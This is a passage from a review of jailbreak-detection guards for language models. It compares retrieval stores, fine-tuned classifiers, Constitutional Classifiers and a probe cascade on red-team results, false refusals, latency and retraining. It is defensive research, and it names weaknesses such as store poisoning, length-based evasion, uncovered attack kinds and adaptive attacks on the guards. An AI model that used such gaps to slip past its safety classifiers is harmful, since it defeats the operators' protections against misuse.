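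Regex did nearly as well on familiar attacks, with a more than 15-fold reduction, but both it and Embedding were noticeably weaker on unfamiliar ones. Guard Few-shot lost less of its effect on unfamiliar attacks, and Defense Prompt sometimes did better on them than on familiar ones. Whether a method kept examples therefore didn't determine how well it generalised. Peng and colleagues single out two guards as holding up better, one parametric and one instance-based, and both used a language model to make the final judgement.

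Guard Fine-tuning and Guard Few-shot are the most directly comparable of the five methods, because both start from Llama Guard 2 and use the same attacks. Fine-tuning did better against both familiar and unfamiliar attacks and caused fewer false refusals. All five made the system refuse more WildChat queries, by margins that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable, and fine-tuning had the smallest effect.

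Two details favoured fine-tuning, however. Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, and they included WildChat queries in its training data. They acknowledge that the guard's low refusal rate may come partly from learning what WildChat queries look like. Guard Few-shot retrieved only attacks, so it judged even a harmless question alongside five jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts to its store might have reduced false refusals.

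Fine-tuning also depended heavily on the synthetic variants. The attack success rate over both test sets was 12 per cent without them and about 1.3 per cent with the full set. Defense Prompt did better than fine-tuning without variants but hardly improved when Peng and colleagues added them. A store may therefore be the better choice for an operator who has only the original examples.

### Later guards with a store

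Later systems store harmless prompts as well as attacks. The guard in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) keeps activations from both. For each query, it retrieves the most similar attacks and harmless prompts, averages each group, and classifies the query by whichever average is closer. A language model then drafts a reply, a second model checks whether the reply and the first verdict were appropriate, and the system adds selected results to its store.

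Leng and colleagues tested the guard on six kinds of attack against each of five open models. On Llama 3, it detected an average of 83 per cent of attacks, compared with 52 per cent for Llama Guard, though the rate for individual kinds ranged from 32 to 100 per cent. The main test appears to contain only attacks, so these figures do not measure false refusals. Leng and colleagues report very few false refusals in separate tests that included harmless prompts.

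In their own ablation, which removes one component at a time, the store contributes little to detection. The table shows average detection rates on Llama 2 across the six kinds of attack.

| Version | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Store alone | 50% |
| Drafting and checking alone | 71% |
| Full system | 70% |
| Llama Guard, for comparison | 44% |

In Leng and colleagues' tests, removing the store lowered detection for four kinds of attack and raised it for the other two, so the average barely changed. They nevertheless conclude that removing it lowers detection for every kind. The store alone missed every attack of one kind and 97 per cent of another. The second model's check supplied most of the detection, but the full system's throughput was only about a quarter of Llama Guard's.

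Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks as the system added what it had seen to its store, and stayed flat when Leng and colleagues turned saving off. A guard that saves its own verdicts also gives attackers a way to poison its store. The system holds new entries aside and makes only some of them permanent, which may reduce this risk, but the ten-round test did not include attackers who tried to poison the store.

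A small store can also fail on ordinary inputs that differ from its examples in some irrelevant way. Ronchetti tested KNNGuard on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, with two language models. Its activation vote had an average AUROC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens but only 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000, where random guessing would score 0.5. Activations change with prompt length, so a long query is far from every short stored example, whatever its content. The AUROC of the full system, which adds the text encoder's vote, fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721.

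Ronchetti then gave KNNGuard a second store of longer prompts and used whichever store matched the query's length. This raised the full system's score on long prompts to 0.886. Scoring long prompts in sections, with the same two stores, raised the score of the activation vote alone to 0.828. These fixes were quick and required no retraining, but someone first had to notice that the original store lacked long examples.

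### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented guards in commercial use are parametric. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its first such guard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on text that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Engineers can cover a new threat by revising the list, generating new text and retraining the classifiers.

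This system added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, considered both figures obstacles to deployment. They retested the design and then developed three successors:

- A single classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, so it can recognise a reply that looks harmless only out of context.
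- A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small one can afford many false alarms, because its alarms lead to a second look and not to a refusal.
- A linear probe replaces the small classifier. It passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the final score combines the probe's output with that of the larger classifier in nearly equal parts.

Red-teamers, people paid to find weaknesses, tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

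| System | Compute, relative to the retested design | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retested | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The latest system adds a little under 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, down from 23 per cent for the retested design. Most of the saving comes from running the larger classifier on only a small share of the traffic. That classifier also costs about a third as much to run as the one it replaced.

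Refusals fell by less than the headline figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05 per cent of requests with the original 0.38 per cent. But their retested version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent, and two of the three successors refused less than the final one.

The red-team results are good but don't establish how much safer the final system is. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that obtained such answers to all eight questions. Four of the attacks on the retested 2025 design were universal. However, at that design's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk attacks, and would produce one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The final system also had a lower rate than the two-classifier system, but this is not evidence that it is more robust. The red-team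 programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did.

The probe has had less testing than the classifiers. It performed almost as well as the larger classifier on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, and combining the two worked better than either alone because their errors overlapped less. But the attackers in those exchanges had been trying to beat other guards. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

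The probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score that opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training loss towards the positions with the highest scores. This penalises the probe for missing the harmful part, but hardly at all for scoring the opening as harmless.

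### Latency

Any guard that screens a prompt before the model answers makes users wait longer. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026) timed LR-Guard, a fine-tuned guard with 8 billion parameters, on one H100 graphics card. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, 2026) timed AdvGuard, which embeds each query and finds the most similar stored query.

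| System | What the time covers | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard | Verdict only, in batches of 50 | 24.7 |
| LR-Guard | Verdict only, one input at a time | 70.3 |
| LR-Guard | Verdict and explanation, one input at a time | 505 |
| AdvGuard | Embedding (median) | 7.5 |
| AdvGuard | Neighbour search (median) | 0.9 |
| AdvGuard | Fine-tuned classifier for single prompts (median) | 8.0 |
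| AdvGuard | Whole system (mean) | 33.0 |

AdvGuard is an unusual retrieval-based guard, designed to stop users from extracting a model's hidden instructions over a series of queries. It stores the session's earlier queries and 10,000 harmless reference queries instead of known attacks, and spends most of its time analysing how the queries are related. But a guard that looked up known attacks would need the same first two steps, which together take about 8.4 milliseconds. Nayan and colleagues sent AdvGuard a continuous stream of queries, so LR-Guard's time for single inputs is probably the fairer comparison.

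A guard's latency depends mainly on the size of the language model it runs, whether or not it has a store, so search does not explain the difference in speed. AdvGuard's embedding comes from a small encoder, and its fine-tuned classifier, also a small model, takes about as long as embedding and search combined. Model size can remain the main factor even with a larger store, because the best graph index described earlier searches 100 million vectors in about a millisecond.

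A retrieval-based guard loses its speed advantage if it passes the retrieved examples to a judging model, which must then process them as well as the query. With five examples about as long as the query, the model processes roughly six times as much text. A guard that writes out its reasoning takes far longer than one that judges directly, with or without retrieved examples. The guard used to train LR-Guard reasons in writing and takes 9.4 seconds to judge one input. Islam and colleagues removed most of that delay by training LR-Guard to do the same reasoning internally.

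### Quick updates and coverage of new attacks

The main argument for a store is again that it can be updated without retraining. *LiSA* (2026) argues that repeated retraining is often impractical because a deployed guard's failures are rare and reach the operator as occasional user reports. Its method leaves the guard's weights unchanged and organises the reports into reusable guidance.

Retraining takes little computation, however. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 with a single pass over 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, adjusting only a small set of added weights. That takes at most about as much computation as screening 36,000 prompts. At the speed LR-Guard reaches when processing prompts in batches, it would take roughly 15 minutes on one H100, or more if the prompts were long. Generating the variants, resetting the threshold and checking the new guard probably take longer. A store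 also needs some checking, since each added attack may cause refusals of similar harmless prompts.

Weekly retraining may be quick enough for jailbreaks that spread between users. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. They retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4 to 0.3 per cent, and worked as well as having people label every prompt.

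This works only while attacks change gradually. If the detector misses a completely new kind of attack, it labels the examples harmless and is then retrained on those wrong labels. For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor missed 4.1 per cent of attacks overall, compared with 0.2 per cent for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed.

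A store has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it covers only prompts whose embeddings lie near a stored example. Leng and colleagues' store alone caught almost none of two kinds of attack, and Regex and Embedding show that retraining or rewriting rules doesn't guarantee wider coverage either. Fine-tuning a language model on many variants of each attack gave the widest coverage. An operator could use both approaches, adding a reported attack to a store immediately and including its variants in the next round of retraining.

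Most of these tests used attacks not designed to beat the guard being tested. With enough effort, adaptive attackers have beaten strong parametric guards. Guards that retrieve known attacks have faced too few adaptive attackers for a firm judgement of how well they resist them.

Both kinds of update also begin only after someone has noticed a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume the operator can recognise harmful replies after the model has sent them, and suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks early. They consider rapid updates best suited to misuse that takes many exchanges to cause damage. If a single answer could cause serious harm, the guard has to stop the attack the first time.
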